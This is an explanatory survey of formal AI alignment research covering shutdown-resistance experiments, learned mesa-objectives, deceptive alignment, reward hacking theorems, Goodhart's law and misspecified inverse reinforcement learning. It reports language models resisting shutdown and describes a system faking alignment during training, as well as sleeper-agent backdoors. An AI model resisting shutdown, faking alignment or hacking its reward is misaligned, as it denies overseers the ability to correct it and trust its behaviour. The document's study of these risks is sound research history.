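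The group's own list of papers stops in 2024, but the group's members have kept publishing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites a 2025 paper by Everitt, Richens, Shah and others that evaluates how goal-directed large language models are. *General agents contain world models* (2025) follows up on the theorem by Richens and Everitt. Carey worked at the trading firm Optiver before joining MATS.

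Researchers have also used causal influence diagrams for other purposes. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language model draw a diagram of its task, consult it before acting and revise it as events unfold. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to study how to get an AI system to report what it knows.

Researchers are still working on the five requirements from 2015. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can, among other things, replace its rewards with a higher constant. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the requirements, and adds an extension for the one about building other agents.

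Experiments now test shutdown directly. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test. It cites a 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, who found that some leading language models resist shutdown when they have unfinished tasks. Theorems about utility functions do not by themselves explain this, because nobody gave these models an explicit utility function. Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience does not require one, so researchers can apply it to language models. Vigilance and caution are harder to test because both depend on what would be good for the user.

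## Learned goals and misspecified rewards: Joar Skalse at Oxford

If the language models that resist shutdown have goals, those goals must have come from training. Joar Skalse and four colleagues wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", an influential account of how training could produce a goal that nobody chose. His doctorate at Oxford dealt with a different danger, that people will specify a machine's goal slightly wrong.

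### Goals that arise in training

Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Skalse and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the only search happened when somebody designed it.

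Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is an optimizer that adjusts a network's numerical weights step by step to improve its score. The trained network may also be an optimizer, if searching through plans is a good way to score well. Hubinger and colleagues call the training method the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Programmers specify the base objective, which is the score that training improves, but not the mesa-objective, which is the standard by which the network's own search ranks its options.

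Suppose an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Seeking doors and seeking red things work equally well there. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that learned to seek doors still succeeds, while one that learned to seek red things navigates competently to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues also offer a loose analogy to evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes but produced people, who have their own goals and may decide not to have children.

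The distinction divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Even if a reward for reaching doors matched what the programmers want, the agent could still learn to seek red things.

The paper's most worrying case is "deceptive alignment". In a February 2021 interview with AXRP, Hubinger illustrated it with mazes that have a green arrow at the end. Suppose a system has learned to seek green arrows but can predict that training will alter it unless it seeks the end of the maze. Its best plan is to go to the end of every maze during training and start seeking arrows once nobody will correct it. Until then, it behaves the same as a system with the intended goal.

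### The five authors

MIRI supported the research and announced the paper in June 2019. The forum version, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, credits the four authors other than Garrabrant with equal contributions. MIRI is the most likely link among them, although the acknowledgements on the paper's first page do not mention how they met. Those acknowledgements thank Christiano, Leike, Shah, Demski and Armstrong, among others, for comments on drafts. The authors wanted to replace an older term, "optimization daemon", because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the trained system sound too much like a person.

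Garrabrant remained at MIRI. Hubinger interned at OpenAI with Christiano and was also a research fellow at MIRI by the time of the AXRP interview. Mikulik turned the argument into a talk for a 2019 summer school and then into an informal essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*. In 2020 he, Everitt, Leike and others co-wrote a DeepMind post on systems that exploit badly specified tasks.

Skalse did his doctorate at Oxford under the computer scientist Alessandro Abate. FHI's doctoral scholarship programme funded his thesis, *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, and he was a member of FHI until it closed. He finished in 2025, ran a start-up he had co-founded and then became a postdoctoral researcher in AI safety, according to King's College London's *Joar Skalse*.

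Between his work on learned goals and his work on reward functions, Skalse wrote about other topics. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2021 paper on why neural networks generalize and another, with Caspar Oesterheld, on reinforcement learning in problems like Newcomb's.

### Why Skalse worked on rewards

Skalse gave his reasons in a forum post, *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), when he had nearly finished his doctorate. He wanted quantitative safety guarantees with explicit assumptions that other people could check, and he thought experiments alone could not provide them for very powerful systems. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, might one day provide them, but he thought it was advancing too slowly. Learning theory already had tools for proving such guarantees.

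He also expected reward functions to remain important even though companies train language models largely on human text. A chess program that only imitates strong players may become slightly better than any of them by combining their best play. To invent new strategies and become far better than they are, it has to search for winning moves, which requires someone to define winning. Skalse expected the same to apply in other fields once people want machines to do things that nobody knows how to do.

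Skalse's research had gone quickly, and he thought that with more attention the field could have a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" within one to three years. He acknowledged that the theory would not help with inner alignment, which might be the bigger problem. His reasons suggest that he preferred a subject in which he could prove things, though he did not say that he had dropped learned goals because they were hard to formalize.

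A reward function may be the wrong way to write down a goal, which is one difficulty for the forecast. Skalse has proved that ordinary reward functions cannot express some reasonable instructions about what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as "you should always be able to get back to this room".

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Garrabrant, who both wrote on the forums, distinguished four mechanisms behind this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski, illustrates one of them with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. The table extends the example to the other three, following the definitions in *The Problem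 with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

| Mechanism | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It is only partly correlated with the goal | The tallest candidate is probably not the best player |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | The tallest person alive may find it hard to run |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal | Thick soles make a player taller but no better |
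| Adversarial | Other people manipulate it | Candidates lie about their height |

This classification helps people recognize a failure, but it does not predict when one will happen. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that this depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. If huge errors are common enough, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and further optimization can become useless or harmful.

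### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse took a different approach with Nikolaus Howe, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger, who had earlier written about existential risk with Critch. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), they asked when an imperfect reward function, or proxy, could ever favour a change for the worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the value of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ its value under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

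$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value | Value under a simplified proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Switching from A to B or C raises both the true value and the proxy value. But switching from C to B raises the proxy value from 2 to 3 and lowers the true value from 3 to 2, so the proxy is hackable. The simplified proxy in the last column treats B and C as equally good, so an agent that maximizes it may choose B instead of C. This proxy is still unhackable, because no switch among these three policies raises it and lowers the true value.

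If such simplifications were generally safe, designers could leave out details that are hard to specify. Skalse and colleagues tested this idea with the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable if the robot must either clean each room or skip it. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

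Even the safe simplifications become hackable if the agent can randomize between policies. In the example with three policies, an agent that follows C with probability 0.75 and A with probability 0.25 gets a true value of $0.75 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 1 = 2.5$ and a simplified proxy value of $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 1 = 1.75$. Switching from this mixture to B raises the proxy value to 2 but lowers the true value to 2.

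The general proof uses the same kind of mixture. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is indifferent among all policies.

1. Some policy is then best under both reward functions, and some policy is worst under both.
2. An agent can follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst with probability $1-\lambda$. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, these mixtures cover every possible value under each reward function.
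3. Any other policy $\pi$ therefore has the same true value as the mixture with some probability $\alpha$, and the same proxy value as the mixture with some probability $\beta$.
4. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than $\pi$ under one reward function and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. (For policy B, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1, which gives the mixture with probability 0.75.)
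5. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

This argument lets the agent pick a policy at random and then stick to it. In a corridor, an agent that picks "always left" or "always right" will reach one end, while an agent that tosses a coin at every step will wander. The theorem also covers agents that look only at their present state, but these need a different proof, which relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state.

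The theorem applies to every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. When all stochastic policies are considered, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward function does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. This result also holds for any set that includes all the small variations of some policy, so considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help. A finite set of policies does allow other unhackable proxies. In his forum summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* (2025), Skalse doubted that this would be much use in practice, since such a proxy can be a barely altered copy of the true reward function.

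Skalse and colleagues concluded that the reward functions machines learn from people are almost certainly hackable. They recommended using such functions only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and testing the policy before anyone relies on it. They mentioned Taylor's quantilizers as an alternative to maximizing reward.

They also conceded that their definition might be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy and the true reward conflict only over behaviour that no agent would discover. A dishwashing robot's reward function, for instance, ranks washing dishes above solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to find a way to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". According to that paper, a better definition of reward hacking would separate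 reasonable proxies from those unrelated to the real goal, and would specify how low the true reward must fall.

### How often optimization goes too far

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023), Skalse and five co-authors next measured how often optimizing a flawed proxy ends up lowering the true reward. They generated small environments of four kinds, including gridworlds and random Markov decision processes. They drew random pairs of reward functions, used one of each pair as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. They then optimized each proxy increasingly hard and recorded the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

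Nearly all of these proxies were hackable under the earlier theorem, yet most did not cause such a fall. The exact figure depends on how the experimenters generated the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for systems in use.

The paper also explains the falls geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction through it. In a simplified version, a walker in a fenced field wants to go north but follows a compass that points 67.5 degrees too far east. Each step takes the walker a little north until they reach a fence that runs from northwest to southeast. From there, the walker can keep going in roughly the compass's direction only by following the fence southeast, which takes them further south.

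Karwowski and colleagues used this picture to decide when to stop training. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, training should stop when the gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its greatest possible rate. In the example, the threshold is $\sin 67.5^\circ$, or about 0.92. The walker's rate is 1 in the open field and 0.38 along the fence, so the walker should stop at the fence.

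This rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any true reward consistent with the known angle might start to fall. The designer also has to know the angle. If the real error is larger than the designer thinks, the rule may give no protection.

### Errors in learned rewards

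Most of Skalse's thesis concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the method Russell proposed for inferring a reward function from behaviour. He was interested in it partly because recordings of behaviour are far more plentiful than explicit human ratings, and partly because some safety researchers rely on it, usually through CHAI's assistance games. He also chose it as a "research whetstone", a problem too hard to solve without deeper progress.

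Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong an algorithm's model of human choice can be before the algorithm reaches false conclusions. In the common model of people who sometimes make mistakes, a person in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ and then acting as well as possible. A larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

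Suppose a commuter takes the coastal road three days out of four and an inland road on the others. The odds are three to one, so $\beta$ times the difference in value between the roads is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If the algorithm assumes that $\beta$ is 1 when it is really 2, it will infer a difference of 1.1 instead of 0.55. It will overestimate every other difference by the same factor, so it will still rank all policies correctly.

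The result is worse if the commuter takes the better road on three days out of four, no matter how small its advantage. The algorithm will still find the better road, but it will infer the same difference between the options whether the choice is trivial or important. It may then misjudge a plan that trades a trivial advantage against an important one. The table gives the results for the three most common models.

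| The algorithm assumes that the person | Errors that still let it find the best policies | Errors that still let it rank all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | It cannot do this even without errors |
| Takes better actions more often, as in the formula | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Balances reward against keeping choices random | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

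A mistake about how much people discount the future removes these guarantees under all three models. Suppose someone values a holiday now at 10 and a better one next year at 15, but halves the value of anything a year away. This person will take the holiday now, because half of 15 is 7.5. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that next year's holiday is worth no more than about 11. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

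These results require the learned reward function to get the best policies or the ranking exactly right, but a nearly right algorithm might be good enough. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) therefore studies whether small errors in the model lead to proportionally small errors in the reward function. Skalse wrote that if they do not, researchers should probably give up on the method. In later work on people who discount in other ways, he found that even a tiny error about discounting can ruin the learned reward function.

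A reward function can also be accurate in training and still be dangerous to maximize. Skalse, Abate, Krueger and three others proved this in a paper on "the perils of optimizing learned reward functions", published in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, according to ML Anthology's *Skalse, Joar Max Viktor*. Suppose a harmful action appears once in 10,000 training examples. The learned reward function scores it at 1 when its true reward is 0, and scores everything else correctly, with the best harmless action at 0.9. The average error is only 0.0001, but an agent that maximizes the learned reward will take the harmful action every time and get a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9. The theory also covers which training examples would rule this out, and what happens if a penalty keeps the agent close to its original behaviour.

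### Why learned goals have no comparable theorem

Skalse could use the Markov decision process, in which reward functions and policies already have exact definitions. The 2019 paper defines an optimizer in words, by what happens inside it, and its authors were unsure whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent goal. Proving a theorem about mesa-optimizers would first require defining which patterns of weights count as a search and which count as an objective.

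In the AXRP interview, Filan asked why the definition did not rely on behaviour, given that gradient descent selects mainly for behaviour and researchers know little about what happens inside networks. Hubinger agreed with both points but said that behaviour in training cannot show whether a system seeks the end of the maze or green arrows. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favour some networks over others that score equally well. This is a good reason to look inside networks, but it also explains why there is no theorem, because nobody can describe those biases precisely enough for large networks.

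Skalse's thesis supports Hubinger's reply. The 2019 paper also defines a "behavioral objective", the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's behaviour. The thesis shows that many reward functions usually fit the same policy, so even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour in one environment may leave its goal uncertain.

Forum readers objected to the vocabulary as well. One pointed out that humans may not qualify as mesa-optimizers, since probably no part of the brain stores an explicit objective. A small network can also learn the wrong goal without any internal search, for example by always going to the nearest key when it should be opening chests. This critic preferred the term "malign generalization". Mikulik partly agreed in a comment, admitting that he usually used "mesa-optimiser" for an intermediate case that the strict definition does not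 cover. Skalse had discussed the ambiguity of the central term in an August 2019 post called "Two senses of 'optimizer'".

Turner complained that the paper calls reward functions "objectives", although in his view reward only shapes a system during training. A co-author answered that the group might not have communicated all its thinking, and Turner accepted that the group had understood the point. The broader term "malign generalization" would cover more failures but be no easier to turn into a theorem, because someone would still have to specify which goal a network had learned.

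Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the unwanted behaviour themselves, as Hubinger and many co-authors did in "Sleeper Agents" (2024). *MISR* (2024), a study of how language models reason about themselves, cites both "Sleeper Agents" and the 2019 paper.

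## How far people explain which ideas were formalized

Skalse helped write an influential paper on learned goals, but proved theorems only after turning to misspecified rewards. Only the second idea was formalized, although the same person carried both. The table compares eleven informal ideas in a similar way.

| Informal idea | People who worked on it | Mathematics already available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
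| Judging unproved mathematical statements | Demski, Garrabrant | Dutch book arguments, theory of computation | Criterion and algorithm |
| Cooperation between programs that read each other's code | Slepnev, Christiano, Critch, Oesterheld | Löb's theorem, program equilibrium | Theorems |
| Self-modification and reward tampering | Everitt, Filan | AIXI, Markov decision processes | Theorems, partial remedies |
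| Machines that learn what people want | Russell, Hadfield-Menell | Inverse reinforcement learning, game theory | Assistance game |
| Low impact | Turner | Markov decision processes | Penalty and experiments |
| Instrumental convergence | Benson-Tilsen, Soares, Turner | Markov decision processes | Theorems about most reward functions |
| Accepting shutdown | Armstrong, Soares, Carey | Utility theory, causal influence diagrams | Partial solutions |
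| Measures that fail as targets | Garrabrant, Skalse | Markov decision processes | Theorem on hackable proxies |
| Learned goals | Hubinger, Garrabrant, Skalse | None for search inside a network | Definitions in words |
| Keeping a goal when one's picture of the world changes | Soares, Fallenstein | None for translating between pictures | No general definition |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky, Christiano | None for idealized wishes | Sketches, no theorem |

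The mathematics behind the ideas in the first eight rows existed before anyone applied it to alignment. The last three ideas had able advocates. Garrabrant, Soares, Christiano and Skalse each worked on at least one of them and on at least one of the first eight.

This comparison is weakened by hindsight, because mathematics looks ready for a problem once somebody has used it there. Löb's theorem was almost sixty years old when the FairBot paper appeared, and its use there still surprised experts. Turner had to find a way to count reward functions before the Markov decision process was much use for studying instrumental convergence. A fairer test would start from a list of problems written down before the results were known.

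### MIRI's list of 2014

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), an early version of their research program, Soares and Fallenstein explained that they chose problems people could not safely leave to an early smarter-than-human machine. Corrigibility was one, because nobody should ask a machine that has reasons to deceive its makers to design a machine that has no such reasons. They did not count computer vision, since a smarter-than-human machine would have good reason to improve its own vision correctly.

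They also wanted problems that were tractable, uncrowded and focused. Tractable problems had concrete questions on which someone could make progress immediately. They considered program verification crucial but excluded it as crowded, because an active community already studied it. Work on focused problems would help people design aligned systems in particular, not just more intelligent ones.

None of these criteria is about who would do the work, but a group with several logicians is likely to find logic tractable. Preferring uncrowded problems also makes a doctorate harder, because a problem that few academics study has few potential supervisors and reviewers.

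Several problems on the list led to substantial results within a few years. Work on logical uncertainty led to logical induction, and CHAI studied how to infer an operator's preferences. Low impact looked harder. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that a machine with physical memory can't avoid affecting the physical world, and that its behaviour influences its programmers, who influence the world in chaotic ways. Turner made progress by modelling the problem as a Markov decision process, which leaves the agent's memory out of the world, and by measuring changes in what the agent could achieve.

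Two other problems were harder to solve. One was how an agent should evaluate actions it will not take. If an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it should assume that the copy will cooperate if the agent cooperates. But the opponent might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or act the same way only 98% of the time, and Soares and Fallenstein had no rule for such cases. MIRI's later functional decision theory needs such a rule but does not provide a general one.

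The other was how to keep a goal when the agent's model of the world changes. Suppose designers tell a machine to make diamond, which they define as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the machine later models the world with quantum physics, its model may have no separate entry for an atom, and someone must specify which patterns count as diamond. Peter de Blanc wrote about this problem at the institute as early as 2011.

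All these problems appeared in the same document and had the same advocates. Researchers made quick progress on the problems for which they could use an existing model that specified the agent, its options and its world. Progress was slower where they still had to work out how to specify these things, which was most of the problem.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. "Extrapolated" means that the AI works out these wishes from people's present ones, and "coherent" means that it acts on the wishes that agree.

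It is easy to extrapolate that a thirsty person reaching for a poisoned glass would refuse it if they knew about the poison. It is much harder to extrapolate what the same person would want after a thousand years of reflection. The answer might depend on which arguments they heard first, and the proposal does not specify which order is correct.

Soares and Fallenstein discussed a similar proposal from Bostrom and judged that the obstacles were still largely philosophical. They called how to act under moral uncertainty a "philosophical problem", but ontology identification, the difficulty with diamond, a technical one.

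Christiano nevertheless sketched formal versions on a blog. In one from 2012, the AI's utility function is whatever a simulated person would write down after thinking for as long as they liked with an extremely powerful computer. This is close to a mathematical definition, so the obstacle was not a lack of people able to write one. But no one has proved that the simulated person would write down anything good, and a proof would require a separate definition of "good".

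### Paul Christiano's two subjects

As a Berkeley doctoral student, Christiano wrote "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013) with the other three participants in MIRI's first workshop. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a version of "this sentence is false", which is contradictory.

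Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability. They required that if the probability of a sentence $\phi$ lies strictly between two fractions $a$ and $b$, the system must be certain of this:

$$a < P(\phi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\phi) < b\big) = 1.$$

Let $G$ be the sentence "the probability of $G$ is less than ½". If $P(G)$ were 0.3, the system would be certain that $P(G)$ was less than ½, and therefore certain of $G$, so $P(G)$ would be 1. If $P(G)$ were 0.7, the system would be certain that $G$ was false, so $P(G)$ would be 0. So $P(G)$ must be exactly ½. The system can then be certain that $P(G)$ is extremely close to ½, but not certain whether it is below ½. The four proved that suitable probabilities exist for all the language's sentences at once. The reflective oracles that Christiano later helped to develop avoid contradiction in much the same way.

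None of this went into Christiano's dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (Christiano, 2017), which he wrote with the theoretical computer scientist Umesh Vazirani as committee chair. The dissertation is about services that learn from their users' feedback. For example, a merchant might pay for good reviews until an online marketplace recommends the merchant to everyone. The learning algorithm would then be meeting its objective without doing what its designers wanted. Alignment researchers would recognize this as a misspecified reward. However, the introduction and conclusion do not discuss advanced AI, and the bibliography contains no work on alignment.

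The mathematics measures regret, which is how much worse the honest users do than they could have done by cooperating. If $H$ is the set of honest users, their regret is

$$\ell(H) - \mathrm{OPT}(H).$$

Here $\ell(H)$ is their total loss from the service's recommendations, and $\mathrm{OPT}(H)$ is what they would have lost if they had all followed the best single rule for choosing merchants. The service is not told who is honest, so for each candidate rule it learns which users' reports to take into account. The guarantee holds for every set $H$ at once.

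The guarantee is stronger when the service has data on who is connected to whom. Suppose each user makes $k$ decisions, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the honest users' social connections lead to people outside $H$. Christiano's bound on the extra regret per user then grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the bound is 0.1 after one decision and 1 after a hundred, or 0.01 per decision, ignoring constant factors.

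Christiano had already published parts of this work at theory conferences in 2014 and 2016, so specialists had accepted the problem as worthwhile. During the same years he was writing about alignment on his blog, and in May 2015 Open Philanthropy interviewed him for its investigation of AI risk (*A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015*, 2015). He probably kept the two separate because a committee of algorithms and learning specialists could readily judge regret bounds, and because he did not need a degree to publish on alignment. This is a guess, since none of these documents gives his own reasons.

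In 2017, the year he finished the dissertation, Christiano, Leike and four others published "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences", which Christiano lists beside the thesis among his publications. People watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. The system then finds a reward function that fits their choices. It assumes that if the clips have total rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, people will prefer the first with probability

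$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

For rewards of 2 and 1, the probability is about 0.73. The agent trains on the fitted reward function while people continue to compare clips. Developers later used this method to train language models, and Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan. The method is a practical answer to part of MIRI's question about learning an operator's preferences, but it comes with no guarantee for a system much more intelligent than the people judging it.

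Christiano did not fully share MIRI's outlook. In *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, Bergal (2019) reported that Christiano saw no good evidence for confident pessimism. He also thought that people could either solve many theoretical problems within 100 years or prove them impossible. In *AMA*, Christiano told forum readers that he had left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment. He did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, rather than at a university.

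A survey of dissertations would miss almost all of Christiano's influence on formal work in alignment, from the FairBot paper to reflective oracles.

### Jacob Steinhardt and unreliable data

Jacob Steinhardt wrote for LessWrong while studying at Stanford under Percy Liang, a machine learning researcher. In a 2014 essay, he brought ideas from the university to the forum by defending frequentist statistics, which many of the site's readers considered inferior to Bayesian methods.

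*Robust learning* (Steinhardt, 2018), a dissertation, is about how to learn from data when some of it may be arbitrarily wrong. One of its central concepts is resilience, which means that removing a small part of a data set barely changes its average. Suppose nine people honestly report a measurement, with values between 4 and 6, and a tenth person lies and reports 1,000. The average of all ten reports is then above 100.

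A statistician can get a better estimate by looking for nine reports whose average moves by at most 0.25 when any one of them is removed. The honest nine pass because none of them is more than 2 away from their average, so removing one moves it by at most $2/8 = 0.25$. Any other nine that pass share eight reports with the honest nine. The average of those eight is within 0.25 of both groups' averages, so the two averages differ by at most 0.5, and the statistician gets a good estimate without finding out who lied.

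Steinhardt's subject resembles Christiano's, and Christiano's dissertation cites related work by Steinhardt. Both wanted guarantees that would hold even when data came from dishonest sources. Their concern about AI may have drawn them to such problems, but the definitions came from learning theory and statistics, and neither subject was on MIRI's list.

Steinhardt kept the two tracks closer together than Christiano did. On his Stanford page, he describes his main research aim as learning algorithms that are reliable and easy for people to reason about. The page also lists a 2015 essay on long-term and short-term challenges in AI safety, and part-time consulting for Open Philanthropy. Robust learning already had conferences and reviewers, so he could work on reliability without asking reviewers to accept an argument about superintelligence. He later joined Berkeley's statistics faculty.

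Steinhardt and Christiano also helped choose problems for others to work on. With four co-authors, they wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which presented side effects and reward hacking as questions for machine learning researchers. Turner found the topic of side effects in that paper.

### Results that needed no doctoral carrier

In "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of FHI proved that some learning algorithms do not learn to prevent or seek interruptions, and that a small change can give others the same property. In "The Shutdown Problem" (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents satisfying some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button.

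Armstrong had worked with MIRI, so personal contact mattered to the first result. But neither result depended on a student taking the idea into a dissertation. Each used mathematics from its authors' own field, as Carey later did with causal diagrams. The shutdown problem attracted people with several kinds of training, so if any one of them had been absent, others would probably still have attempted an answer, but in a different form.

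Written research agendas also spread ideas. Mallah (2017) wrote a survey of safety research for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and acknowledged that it "borrows heavily" from MIRI's agenda. A reader could learn about MIRI's research problems from the survey without meeting anyone at MIRI, but at least eight of the fifteen people who gave Mallah feedback had worked there or written papers with its staff. In a field this small, the influence of documents is hard to separate from that of people.

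### Supervisors, reviewers and funders

A supervisor's field predicts the mathematics in a dissertation quite well. Leike used AIXI under Hutter, Turner used Markov decision processes under a specialist in reinforcement learning, and Christiano proved bounds on algorithms under Vazirani. But students also choose their supervisors. Everitt and Carey, for instance, were interested in the methods they would later use before they started their doctorates. Carey advises beginning with a safety problem and then looking for tools, but doctoral students do not always work in that order.

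Peer review had more effect on how researchers presented their ideas. Nate Soares (2018), in a strategy post written with other MIRI staff, complained that AI had no venue for results whose main value was to make a question less confusing. Such results often sound obvious once stated. Soares also apologized for having written academic papers that poorly explained what had originally confused him. The lack of a venue could discourage people from submitting work on ideas that still lack a definition, but it does not explain why those ideas also lack theorems on the forums, where nobody has to satisfy a reviewer. Turner's account of academic incentives is better evidence because he described how they affected his own choice of problems.

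Funding helps explain who could continue working. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Turner, FHI supported Skalse, and Open Philanthropy supported Cohen. But an Australian Research Council grant supported the work on corrupt rewards, so not every result depended on funders focused on AI risk. Donors also supported MIRI for years while its researchers worked on problems that still had no satisfactory definition.

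Funders can still influence which subjects become popular. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than \$205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. The article quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who attributed a surge of interest in one kind of interpretability research to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". This is one critic's judgment, but if he is right, donors have more power over a popular experimental field than the history of these theorems suggests.

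### When MIRI stopped publishing by default

In the same 2018 post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He expected half-finished ideas to be of little use to outsiders and explaining them to slow the research. MIRI also worried that a better understanding of alignment might help others build more powerful AI. Researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed sessions because they did not have to judge in advance whether their ideas were dangerous.

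Soares compared early work on alignment to Michael Faraday's notebooks. Faraday understood a great deal about electromagnetism but couldn't put it into equations, which James Clerk Maxwell later did. Soares took this to mean that MIRI could wait until its ideas were clearer before explaining them. The example also supports explaining ideas early, since Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work.

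The policy makes the record after 2018 harder to interpret. Soares mentioned having solved the original version of a problem on MIRI's list, about how an agent can trust its successors, and said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Researchers may therefore have proved theorems about some ideas without publishing them. Soares also expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback and attract donors. MIRI still published some research, including the paper on learned goals, which it announced the following year.

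MIRI later replaced research with public communication and policy as its top priority, because its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time (MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected agent foundations work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding.

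The change left Demski without a job. Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process had taken up much of the first half of the year, and that applications for grants and jobs followed. A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and thought many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. MIRI's leaders ended the program because of their forecasts about AI, and the people who knew its research problems best were still available to work on them.

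### What counts of papers can show

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a bibliometric study, analysed 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 academic preprints. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work in the preprints, and a few authors dominated research on foundations. This fits the impression that a small number of people had a large influence, but the study does not trace individual ideas or authors from the forum into universities.

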